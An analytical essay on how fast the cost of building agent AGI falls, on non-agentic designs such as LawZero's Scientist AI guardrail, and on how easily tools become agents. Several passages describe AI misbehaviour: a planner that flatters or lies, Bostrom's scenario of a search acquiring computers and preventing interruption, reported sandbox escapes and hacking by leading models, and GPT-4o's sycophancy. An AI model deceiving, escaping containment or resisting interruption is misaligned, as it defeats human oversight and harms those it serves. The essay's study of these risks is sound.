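The factor *a* is hard to estimate because old and new models rarely have scores on the same tests. To address this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and estimated both from 1,324 scores. Two models that share no benchmark can then be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Cunningham and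 colleagues used in their calculation about self-improvement, works the same way.

They then related a model's capability *C* to the computing *F* that went into training it:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability increases with extra computing, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, developers can reach the same capability with exp(Δ*b*/*k*) times less computing. Ho and his co-authors estimated *k* at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, each of which used one recipe at several sizes. Among leading models *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so reaching the same capability took about 6 times less computing each year (exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6).

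The estimated wait depends almost entirely on *k*, which comes from twelve models. The Llama 2 family alone gives a fourfold gain a year, and Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold gain. The full range is from no gain to fiftyfold, so the wait in the example could be anywhere from 1.1 to 13.7 years. The equation also assumes that an improvement helps small and large training runs equally.

Algorithmic progress also helps whoever is first. Leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year on this scale, and Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms would have delivered about 0.3 units of that yearly gain even with no growth in computing. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Nobody can say where an agent AGI would fall on the scale, so even a perfect estimate of *a* would not tell us when one could be built.

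*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI's technical governance team, measures the rate of catch-up more directly. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, it tracks the least training compute that any model had used to reach that score by each date. The slope of the line through those records is the rate of catch-up. The median slope is sixteenfold a year, and a mean weighted toward the scores with better data is about sixtyfold. The author's overall guess is twentyfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

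Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba illustrate such a rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took roughly a tenth of the computing to train, and did better on the tests. It also wrote far longer answers, which made it more expensive to run. The index scores don't account for running costs, so the estimate includes newer reasoning models' savings in training but not the higher running costs that partly offset them.

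Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected in the discussion below *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that two unusually wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. When the author reran the analysis without them, the weighted mean fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16, and Shah withdrew the claim. His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the slopes for different scores ranged from about twofold to almost 30,000-fold a year, a bad sign for a method that should measure one thing. For example, Grok 3 was the first to reach one score, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with much less compute, even though algorithms had not improved tenfold in that week.

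Still, Shah agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up, and he and the author disagreed much more about method than about how fast the barrier falls. For the year to September 2026, Shah forecast roughly a thirteenfold fall in the computing needed to match a particular DeepSeek model, while the author forecast twentyfold.

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of which Ho was also the lead author. It covered only the pre-training of language models up to 2023, meaning the long initial run on text before any tuning. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, Ho acknowledges that all these numbers are weak, including his own, and that one critic's objection to the 2024 study may be devastating. His best guess, which includes later tuning, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

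### Does a small builder get the whole gain?

Gundlach, Fogelson and their co-authors dispute that a year of algorithmic progress is worth the same to everybody. They trained small language models with various modern improvements removed, to see how much more computing was needed without each one. Most of the improvements cut the computing needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together cut it by less than a factor of ten. That is far less than the 22,000-fold gain the 2024 study estimated for 2012 to 2023.

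They traced most of the difference to the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text in sequence, to transformers. The transformer needed about 8 times less computing than the LSTM to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They extrapolated the advantage to 352-fold at the amount of computing typical of notable models in 2023, which was far less than the largest training runs used. A better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from contributed another factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The extrapolation is enormous, since the largest transformer they trained had 29 million parameters, but their finding that the advantage grows with scale fits what developers have reported about transformers generally.

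If Gundlach and colleagues are right, past rates of progress are a poor guide to what a follower will save. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year as developers scale up, even if nobody invents anything. A modern variant that activates only part of the network at a time has an advantage of about twofold over an ordinary transformer, and that advantage doesn't grow with scale. A follower copying a present-day model starts from a transformer, so the part of *a* that came from moving ever larger training runs to a better architecture is already in *K*, and the follower can't gain it again.

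Scale also matters for discovering better algorithms. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* presents a survey of past work, which found that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of computing to develop and validate. A small actor may therefore have to wait for a large one to find and publish the next big saving. In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, Forethought asks whether algorithms would have improved more slowly if companies had built fewer data centres. That question is still open, but if they would have, limits on computing slow the fall of the barrier both directly and by slowing algorithmic progress.

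Better data may explain much of what people call algorithmic progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of published model recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At their largest computing budget, the newest data cut the computing needed 12-fold compared with 2019, and the newest recipe cut it 3.7-fold. Changing both cut it 1.57-fold a year. That rate is probably too low for the frontier, because the runs were tiny and many improvements in model design keep huge training runs from breaking down, which doesn't help small ones. Patel and Han also suspect that careful filtering of text matters less for large models.

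The table applies the central estimates to the example, with a hundredfold gap between cost and budget and *h* at 1.4.

| Source | What it covers | *a* per year | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small pre-training runs, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 5.8 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, extrapolated from small runs, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 4.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Leading models, without distilled ones | 6 | 2.2 years |
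| Epoch AI (Ho's guess) | All training | 10 | 1.7 years |
| MIRI, median | Cheapest model at each score, 2023–2025 | 16 | 1.5 years |
| MIRI, weighted mean | The same | 60 | 1.0 years |

The high figures in the table describe followers who can learn from a better model that already exists, and the low ones mostly describe what researchers achieve without that help. A follower with access to a leading model's answers should probably expect a figure of about 10 or 20, and one working alone perhaps 2 to 6. Even at the slow end, a hundredfold gap in funding closes within about six years.

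### Hardware and running costs

Hardware improves much more slowly than software on nearly all of these estimates, and the available price data are older. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses a 2024 Epoch AI estimate of about 30% a year. Taking *h* as 1.3 instead of 1.4 would lengthen the wait at *a* = 3 only from 3.2 to 3.4 years. However, the estimate predates the rush to build data centres in 2025 and 2026. A follower who rents chips pays the market price, and heavy demand can keep that price up even as chips improve.

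An agent AGI would also have to be affordable to run. *The Price of Progress* combines benchmark results with archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025, and finds that the price of reaching a given score on science, mathematics and programming tests fell five- to tenfold a year. To isolate the part due to algorithms, the paper uses open-weight models, where competition leaves little room for a mark-up, and divides out the improvement in hardware, which leaves a fall of about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay of February 2026, lists this figure beside two others that imply halving times of six to eight months. The threefold figure in *The Price of Progress* is for running models, whereas the 2024 study's threefold figure is for training them, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks.

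The leading models have also become more expensive to run on these tests. The price rose between 3- and 18-fold a year because the models grew and reasoned at greater length. OpenAI spent around $3,000 per task when its o3 model took a test of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI. If the first agent AGI were as expensive to run, it might be able to do a person's job long before it made economic sense to use it. The high price might not last long, because the price of achieving high scores fell fastest. On the science test, it fell 31-fold a year for the best group of models and only 1.7-fold for the weakest.

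### What share comes from narrow research?

Narrow research affects *a* through the algorithms, data and skills it passes on to general systems. Suppose 30% of the gain at *a* = 3 came from narrow work. Because gains multiply, we apply that share to the logarithm of *a*, so narrow research contributes a factor of 3^0.3, or about 1.4, and everything else contributes 3^0.7, or about 2.2. Stopping all narrow research would then lengthen the wait in the example from about 3.2 to 4.2 years. At *a* = 16 the same share would add only half a year.

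The 30% is invented, and no source establishes it or any other figure. The nearest thing to a measurement is METR's (2026) analysis of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up, in 77 steps. METR's analyst, with help from an AI model, recorded where the idea for each step came from. Ideas imported unchanged from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7-fold speed-up, ideas adapted from elsewhere gave 3.0-fold, and ideas invented for the contest gave 1.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, about 86% of the speed-up came from ideas that originated outside the contest.

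Most of the ideas borrowed from outside came from other work on language models, not from narrow AI. But at least one has a narrow origin. Step 11 adapted a pattern of shortcuts from U-Net, a network that researchers designed in 2015 to trace cells in microscope images. The contest also produced Muon, a training method later used for the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

Gundlach, Fogelson and their co-authors attribute 72% of the logarithmic gain up to 2023 to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Narrow work could therefore account for most of a decade's progress if the translation research behind the transformer counts as narrow, or for almost none if it counts as early research on general language models. Even the larger share would be little guide to the effect of a ban that started now, because the transformer already exists. Patel and Han's data results suggest a smaller share today,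 since the people who assemble and filter web text at this scale mostly do it to train general models.

Older work compared how fast narrow fields progressed but didn't examine how much they contributed to general AI. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as better hardware to progress in areas such as chess programs. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting calculator, starts from the rate of algorithmic progress in computer vision, about 2.5-fold a year, and has the user choose a "domain transfer multiplier" to convert it into a rate for general systems. The multiplier represents how fast general AI improves relative to vision, regardless of how many of the ideas came from vision research.

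### How far behind are open-weight models?

The gap between closed models and open-weight models, whose parameters are published, is another measure of how quickly others catch up. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its capability index. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points.

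The gap seems longer on hacking skills. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that on short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In long simulated attacks on a network, it matched closed models released about seven months earlier. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months during most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber index, and about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

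These estimates of the lag may be too short. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also acknowledges that private testers sometimes run open models through outside companies that serve them badly, which would exaggerate the gap.

The lag can't simply be converted into a value of *a*. If an open-weight developer has a tenth of the leader's budget, the cost formula gives a seven-month lag only if *a* × *h* is about 50 a year, and a four-month lag only if it is 1,000. Hardly anyone believes the second number. Followers catch up that fast partly because they work on the same ideas at the same time as the leader, and then borrow what they can.

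Once a model is published for download, anyone content to use it doesn't have to pay to train their own. After GLM-5.2 was released, for example, other actors could download it and pay only to run it. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 at the developer's advertised prices, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far. If a company released an agent AGI this way, *K* would drop from perhaps billions of dollars to the price of some computers, and no later decision could reverse the drop. Publishing only the methods lowers *K* less, because followers can skip many of the failed experiments but still have to pay for training.

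Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller or newer model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, also shortens the lag. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the computing. But someone must first have trained the teacher, and Ho points out that distillation makes existing capabilities cheaper without giving access to higher ones. It may also copy some skills better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found Kimi K3 to be the best open-weight model on offensive cyber tasks, yet far behind the leading American models, and suggests distillation as a possible reason.

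Secrecy slows the barrier's fall. A laboratory can withhold its methods, restrict who may query its models, or keep its best model to itself so that outsiders can't distil it. Secrecy can also make the measured lag shorter than the true one. If a company uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, and an open-weight rival matches it four months after the release, comparing release dates gives a lag of four months when the true lead was ten. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps in cyber skill that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

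For someone who wants to keep agent AGI in few hands, these differences in access probably matter more than the share of progress that comes from narrow research. In the example, where that share was an invented 30%, ending narrow research added about a year to a wait of 3.2 years. Publishing the parameters would remove the wait.

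## Can AI be general without being an agent, and how hard is it to add agency later?

A company that publishes a general model's parameters loses control over what people connect the model to. Even if the model only answers questions, its release may bring agent AGI closer, depending on how much work it takes to turn a tool into an agent. Tallinn thought in 2011 that this work was trivial, and Karnofsky thought that sensible people wouldn't want to do it. Developers have been turning general language models into agents since 2023, which provides some evidence on both points.

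### Three designs

Karnofsky's planner, the short program described in his published 2011 emails with Tallinn, would get its generality from one function that predicts the outcome of any action. He saw no reason for that function to affect the outside world. He argued that a program that compares actions must be able to estimate what each would lead to without carrying it out, as people do all the time. He also thought that nearly all existing software worked this way, making suggestions to a person until somebody connected it to something that acts.

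Generality could also come from many programs instead of one. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, called this Comprehensive AI Services. Each service does a bounded task and stops. A translation service, for instance, takes a text and returns a translation. Knowledge of chemistry or history would improve its translations, but it would not need plans about anything else. The collection becomes general because some services develop new ones. If a hospital wanted a program to spot fractures, development services would clarify the request, suggest designs, train and test a candidate, and monitor it after release. The finished program would not contain the services that built it and could not rewrite itself.

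Drexler's proposal is only partly a tool design, since it allows for driverless cars and other agents with limited jobs. He considers a single self-modifying agent with open-ended goals unnecessary. He also says that "comprehensive" means in effect the same as "general" in AGI, which makes the services as capable as an AGI agent by definition. It remains an open question whether anyone could build such a collection of services, and whether it would be as cheap as a single system.

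Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part of it generates theories to explain the available data, and another uses those theories to give the probability that a statement is true. If asked whether a drug lowers blood pressure, it would consider several explanations of the trial results, including chance and badly run trials, and might answer 70%. Bengio and his colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's intelligence, its range of possible actions and how strongly it pursues goals. Karnofsky's planner limits the range of actions, because it only prints a report. Scientist AI is supposed to go further by having no goals about what happens in the world, even hidden ones. To avoid predictions that fulfil themselves, such as an election forecast that changes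 votes, people could ask it what would happen if its answer had no influence.

### What LawZero has shown so far

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in 2025 to build Scientist AI. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, LawZero's backers include Tallinn, who had been very doubtful about Karnofsky's planner.

LawZero's main result is a mathematical argument about the predictor, the part of the system that assigns probabilities. It was published in July 2026 as *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Before training, another program would relabel most of the text as claims, so that "the vaccine is safe" becomes "this author wrote in 2021 that the vaccine is safe". The predictor then has to estimate whether the claim is true as part of explaining why somebody made it. This lets people ask for its estimate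 of the truth instead of an imitation of what a person would say.

The other requirement is that training must never reward a predictor for what happens after people use its predictions. Developers may record those events as data for a later training run but may not use them to choose between versions of the current predictor. Chatbot training breaks this rule whenever it rewards answers for pleasing the people who rate them.

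A guardrail checks each answer before release. It asks the predictor how much releasing the answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with saying nothing, and withholds the answer if the increase is above a threshold. To cause a harm that takes many steps, a dangerous predictor would therefore have to underestimate the danger again and again in a coordinated way. The paper bounds the chance that training produces such a predictor:

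P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that do about equally well on the training objective, measured before training favours any of them. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. With invented values of one in a billion for *R* and 1,000 for *C*, the chance would be at most one in a million. If *C* were 100 million instead, the limit would be 10%.

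The inequality is little more than bookkeeping, so the argument depends on whether *C* and *R* are small. The paper gives reasons to expect this but measures neither. *R* should be small because coordinated mistakes are rare among all the mistakes a predictor could make, and *C* should be small because nothing in training directly rewards causing harm. However, training might still favour dangerous predictors for some reason nobody has thought of. The paper also acknowledges that a predictor might hold beliefs it can't express in words, and it sets out requirements for the relabelling program without supplying one.

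The argument also does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges these limits, says that LawZero is researching agentic extensions, and describes the experiments that would test the assumptions as proposals. Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing to train and evaluate the main components at scale. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, a promotional article. Scientist AI's first use will be to monitor other companies' agents and block harmful actions. Bengio told reporters at the launch that such a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, which would require training it on the scale of the leading models. There is not yet any evidence about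 whether a Scientist AI could match an ordinary language model of the same size.

### Plans that people cannot check

In his 2012 reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky argued that a powerful planner would contain most of the difficult parts of an agent. Both need a model of the world, an understanding of what the user wants and a method for finding good plans. A planner can't score every possible action, so it has to search in clever ways and return a good plan, not necessarily the best one. The plan therefore depends on what the search finds easily as well as on the user's goal.

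His example was the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can count the moves in a proposed solution, but researchers needed about thirty years of mathematics and a lot of computing to show that 20 moves are always enough and to write a program that finds such solutions. To match this, a machine would have to do original research and write new programs, not just imitate human prediction on faster hardware.

Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check the plans. If a player asks Deep Blue why it recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a planner claims that a certain DNA sequence produces a protein that cures cancer, nobody can confirm this by reading the sequence. Requiring understandable plans doesn't solve the problem, because the program then has to score explanations as well as plans. A program that scores explanations by how pleased the user is will tend to flatter,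 and one that scores them by whether the user gets the desired result may lie to bring that result about.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a tool that searches widely for solutions may return one that meets the user's criterion in a way the user never intended. In one experiment he described, a program was supposed to evolve a circuit that produced a regular signal, but the circuit it found worked as a radio, picking up and amplifying signals from nearby computers. Bostrom added that a sophisticated program might plan its own search, and that the best plan could begin with acquiring more computers and stopping people from interrupting it.

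In 2011 Tallinn raised an early version of this concern, that the calculating might itself be dangerous. Karnofsky replied that prediction was a formula applied to data, and that computers evaluate complicated formulas all the time without interfering in the world. His description fits a language model with no access to other software, which performs a set amount of arithmetic for each word and cannot get more hardware halfway through. Bostrom's concern applies to systems that can reach outside resources while they search. Be Giant reports that leading models in controlled tests have escaped their sandboxes, the closed-off computers meant to contain them, and hacked into other organisations. These incidents are evidence about agents, because the models had software tools to act with.

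Defenders of non-agentic designs have partial answers to the problem of checking. Drexler distinguishes a system that forecasts the result of each option from one rewarded in training for the actual outcome. A consultant paid for accurate forecasts has no reason to push the client towards a particular option, but one paid according to the final outcome does. Drexler also proposes having independent services criticise each other's plans, though he admits that competition may still favour systems whose messages are appealing and harmful. Scientist AI would break its reasoning into written statements and give each a probability, so a reviewer could see where an argument was weak.

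These measures should help most where people can also test the plan. Biologists can't tell from a DNA sequence what it will do, but they can make the protein and see. People can't test a plan to reform a country's economy in this way before the country commits to it, and a superhuman adviser would be most valuable for plans of this kind.

### Would abundant services make an agent easier to assemble?

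Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, published comments on Drexler's proposal in 2019, calling the ideas important but doubting many of the conclusions. He developed a related argument in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). Developers can train a system directly on a task like translation because they can collect millions of examples, but they can't do this for running a large company, where examples are few and decisions take years to play out. A system would probably have to learn general skills elsewhere and apply them to such jobs, as people do.

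Drexler's model includes services that coordinate other services, and he could say that one of those would run the company. But that coordinator would need broad skills and a view of the whole business over years, so it would be hard to distinguish from the agent he considered unnecessary. General language models also support Ngo's view, since one model now does translation, programming and much else that Drexler expected separate services to do. Drexler's separation between development and use has held up better, since companies generally train a new model separately and keep the current model's parameters fixed while customers use it.

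Drexler conceded that AI services would help someone build an agent, writing that systems able to provide such services at a superhuman level "would lower barriers to the development of AGI". He saw no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and he expected somebody to build AGI unless others actively prevented it. He hoped that defenders would by then have equally good services for security and for solving the control problem.

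He also argued that abundant services would reduce the reward for building an AGI agent, because people could already buy nearly everything it might do. That is reasonable for a company deciding where to invest, but a smaller reward would do much less to deter a researcher who wants to be first, or a group that wants a system that won't refuse its orders. Since a single project is enough to defeat an attempt to prevent AGI agents, the low cost of the parts needed to build one probably matters more here than weak demand.

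### The master program

Tallinn first made what may be called the conversion argument on 13 May 2011. He imagined an oracle able to improve its own code but restrained from doing so, and said the arrangement was unstable, because anyone could connect it to a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal. His example was a program that keeps asking the oracle which packets of data to send over the internet in order to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. In outline, a master program is very short:

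```
repeat until the goal is reached:
    ask the tool what to do next, given the goal and the record so far
    carry out its answer
    add the result to the record
```

Karnofsky replied that connecting a car to Google Maps was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". He later conceded that the extension was probably simple, but added that a program that could only send packets might accomplish less than a well-funded, able-bodied human. Bengio and his colleagues agree with Tallinn about their own design. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, they warn that a bad actor could turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it how to achieve a goal and feeding back the results of each action. They would rely on guardrails, security and law to prevent this.

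The loop is trivial only if the tool can accept any goal, interpret whatever happened last, and give an answer that ordinary software can carry out. The tool must also be right often enough. If a job takes 50 steps and the tool gets each one right 95% of the time but can't correct mistakes, the job succeeds about 8% of the time (0.95^50). At 99% per step the figure is 61%, and at 99.9% it is 95%. A tool that seems excellent to a person who reads every answer can therefore be nearly useless in a loop. An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes can do much better than this calculation implies.

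A protein-structure model fails most of these requirements. AlphaFold, described in *Highly Accurate Protein Structure Prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021), takes a sequence of amino acids and predicts the shape into which the protein should fold, with a measure of confidence. It cannot be given a goal, but a programmer can put a loop around such a model. Anishchenko and colleagues did this with an earlier structure predictor in *De Novo Protein Design by Deep Network Hallucination* (2021). Their program started from random sequences, changed them a little at a time and tended to keep changes that made the predicted shape more sharply defined. Of the 129 resulting proteins they made in bacteria, 27 behaved as the designs implied, and the three whose structures they determined closely matched the predictions.

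The loop turned a predictor into a designer, so Tallinn's argument holds for narrow tools. But the resulting system can only choose amino acids, and anyone who wants an agent AGI still has to build all of the generality. The narrow model is useful to them mainly as a tool for an agent that is already general.

A general language model is a much better candidate for turning into an agent. It accepts any goal that a person can write down, it can read an error message or a web page, and it can write commands that a computer can run. Its training text is full of people making plans and reporting how they went. When ChatGPT appeared, the only doubt was whether it would be reliable enough.

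### From chatbots to working agents

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a general tool that could only reply in text. Less than four months later, on 23 March 2023, OpenAI announced plugins that let ChatGPT call outside software. A week later, the programmer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, which was almost exactly Tallinn's master program. AutoGPT prompted GPT-4 to break a goal into steps and choose a command, such as searching the web or writing a file. It then ran the command and included the result in the next prompt.

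Within a few days, a member of the public used AutoGPT for a project called ChaosGPT, with instructions to destroy humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted threats on Twitter, but achieved nothing. The attempt was similar to Tallinn's oxygen example, which had sounded far-fetched.

AutoGPT was popular but mostly didn't work. It repeated steps, lost track of what it had done and strayed from its goal. *GAIA* (Mialon and colleagues, 2023) tested it on questions that are simple for people but require several steps of searching, reading and calculating. AutoGPT correctly answered about 14% of the easiest questions, compared with 9% for GPT-4 alone. On the middle level, it answered 0.4%, compared with 2.6% for GPT-4 alone. People correctly answered 92% of all the questions. *WebArena* (Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested whether agents could complete errands on realistic websites. The best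 GPT-4 agent completed about 14% of them, and people completed 78%.

Later scaffolds were better, and results on SWE-bench, a test built on real bug reports, show how much they helped. GPT-4 Turbo fixed 1.3% of the bugs when it was given a bug report and some possibly relevant files and had to write a repair in one go. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) gave the same model commands for browsing and editing files and let it run the code, and it fixed 12.5%. On a smaller set of bugs, the model fixed under 3% in a single attempt, between 7% and 11% with only an ordinary command line, depending on whether it saw a worked example first, and 18% with the full scaffold. Letting the model run ordinary commands in a loop therefore provided a good part of the gain, and careful design of the commands provided the rest.

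But an agent that fixes one bug in eight isn't much use. The best comparison for the next stage of improvement keeps the scaffold fixed and changes the model. The SWE-agent team later wrote mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines that gives a model a command line and little else. With it, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o fixed about 22% of the bugs in a checked subset of SWE-bench, and Claude Sonnet 4, released six months later, fixed about 65%.

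The two models differ in many ways, so the whole improvement can't be credited to agent training. DeepSWE, a July 2025 project by Agentica and Together AI, better isolates the effect of that training. The developers trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight general model, with reinforcement learning on about 4,500 programming tasks, rewarding it when the repaired program passed its tests. Its success rate rose from about 23% to 42%.

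| What changed | What stayed the same | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt replaced by SWE-agent's scaffold | GPT-4 Turbo | 1.3% → 12.5% |
| GPT-4o replaced by Claude Sonnet 4 | mini-SWE-agent | 22% → 65% |
| Reinforcement learning added | Qwen3-32B and its scaffold | 23% → 42% |

The top row uses a different set of bugs from the others, so the gains can't be added up. Many of the bugs and their fixes were also public before the newer models were trained, which may have inflated the later scores. Still, scaffolds seem to have given early models their first real ability to act, and better models seem to have contributed most of the progress since. Scaffolds have become simpler while agents improved, which would be strange if scaffolds were the main cause of the improvement.

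The same happened with other kinds of work. In February 2025, OpenAI released deep research, a system that searches the web and writes reports, after training it with reinforcement learning on tasks that required a browser and a programming language. OpenAI reported that it scored 67% on the GAIA benchmark, where GPT-4 had scored 15% even with a person choosing its plugins. In January 2025, OpenAI's Operator, also trained with reinforcement learning to use a screen and mouse, scored 58% on the WebArena benchmark.

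It took a little over two years to get from a useful general tool to a useful agent. Anthropic released a preview of its programming agent Claude Code on 24 February 2025, about 27 months after ChatGPT and 23 months after GPT-4. The gap is longer if a useful agent must be able to work unsupervised for a whole day. Much of that time went into improving the underlying models, which also made them better tools.

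Those two years are a poor guide to how long the next conversion will take, because the first developers had to find out what works. DeepSWE's training ran for six days on 64 chips, or about 9,200 chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip-hour, that is about $23,000, well under 1% of what the computing for Qwen3-32B itself must have cost. In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they reviewed, including teaching models to use tools, improved results as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have. The techniques typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

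So a company that publishes a general tool as capable as an AGI should expect others to make agents from it within weeks. Keeping the parameters private and offering only a chat service would slow them down, since outsiders could not retrain the model. They could still call the service in a loop, as Richards did, until the company noticed and cut them off.

### The predictions of 2012

Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that we should by default picture AGI working as a tool. Developments since 2022 support him in several ways. The first widely used general systems were tools, and they were useful for about two years before agents were. They also understand ordinary requests well, including much that the user leaves unsaid. In his 2011 program, this was the job of `understand`, which he had listed among the easier functions. His idea that a single method of prediction could produce broad ability also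 looks better than Yudkowsky's doubts about it, given how much ability came from training networks to predict the next word. Karnofsky had expected the method to come from copying the brain, though, and it did not.

His view of how people would behave has held up poorly. In June 2011 he wrote that people don't connect software to something that acts until they are very confident that doing so is safe. OpenAI and thousands of AutoGPT users connected a general model to the internet within four months, when the main thing they knew about how it behaved as an agent was that it was unreliable.

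Yudkowsky had warned that Karnofsky was generalising from the software people notice. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without anyone's approval, and trading programs place orders too quickly for anyone to approve them. He expected developers to leave people out wherever getting human advice was more trouble than it was worth. Companies' rush to build agents fits this expectation, and the economic pressure behind it has grown. He was also right that a planner would have to write programs to solve hard problems. Chatbots became much better at calculation once they could write and run code, which already gives a tool some ability to act.

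People still disagree about Yudkowsky's warnings that a planner would misread its user. Some readers of the old debate point out that chatbots rarely take instructions in absurdly literal ways, and conclude that he exaggerated how hard it is to convey what people want. His defenders answer that he was worried about what a system optimises, and that a system can understand a request and still answer dishonestly. Flattery is a good example. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively agreeable after training that gave weight to users' approval. Yudkowsky had described almost the same failure in a system that only talks.

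Both men were writing about machines far more capable than people, and nobody has yet had to decide whether to follow a superhuman plan that no one can check. But we can compare Tallinn's summary of Karnofsky's position in June 2011 with the systems that exist now. The claim that the first AGI would be a tool was right if chatbots are a fair stand-in for it. Chatbots' flattery counts against the claim that the tool would have no harmful side effects, though it has been a fairly mild problem so far. The prediction that people would leave the tool as it was held until March 2023.

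## Can people using tools keep up with autonomous agents?

Companies rushed to build agents after 2023, but that doesn't show whether an agent does better work than a person with a good tool. The best-known argument that agents will do better is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen first posted in 2016, partly in answer to Karnofsky. Gwern argues that agents will cost less, because nobody has to approve what they do, and be more intelligent, because the ability to act helps a system learn and reason. If both arguments hold, people who insist on tools will lose business, and perhaps wars, to people who use agents.

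### What a human reviewer costs

The argument about cost uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a step takes a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Even eliminating a step that takes 10% of the time raises output by only about 11%, because the rest of the job remains. In Gwern's example of high-frequency trading, a person accounts for half the delay in each decision, so speeding up the rest of the system can at most double its speed.

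Suppose an engineering task takes 40 hours, including 4 hours in which a colleague reviews the result. If AI does everything except the review 100 times faster, the other 36 hours shrink to 0.36 and the whole task takes 4.36 hours, about nine times faster than before. As long as the colleague still spends 4 hours on the review, no further improvement in the AI can make the task more than ten times faster. An agent that also does the review 100 times faster would finish in 0.4 hours.

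The relative gap widens as AI gets faster. At 10 times human speed, the task takes 7.6 hours with human review and 4 hours without, so review nearly doubles the time. At 1,000 times human speed, it takes about 4 hours with review and less than 3 minutes without.

Whether the reviewer is worth it depends on the errors they catch. Human review adds 3.96 hours, which costs $396 at $100 an hour. If it prevents a serious error in 2% of cases, it pays for itself when such an error costs more than $396 / 0.02 = $19,800. More generally, review is worthwhile when

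*q* × *L* > *c* + *d*

where *q* is the chance that it prevents a serious error, *L* is the loss from that error, *c* is the cost of the review and *d* is whatever the delay costs in lost business. A mistake in an internal memo rarely costs $19,800, but a mistake in a bridge can cost far more.

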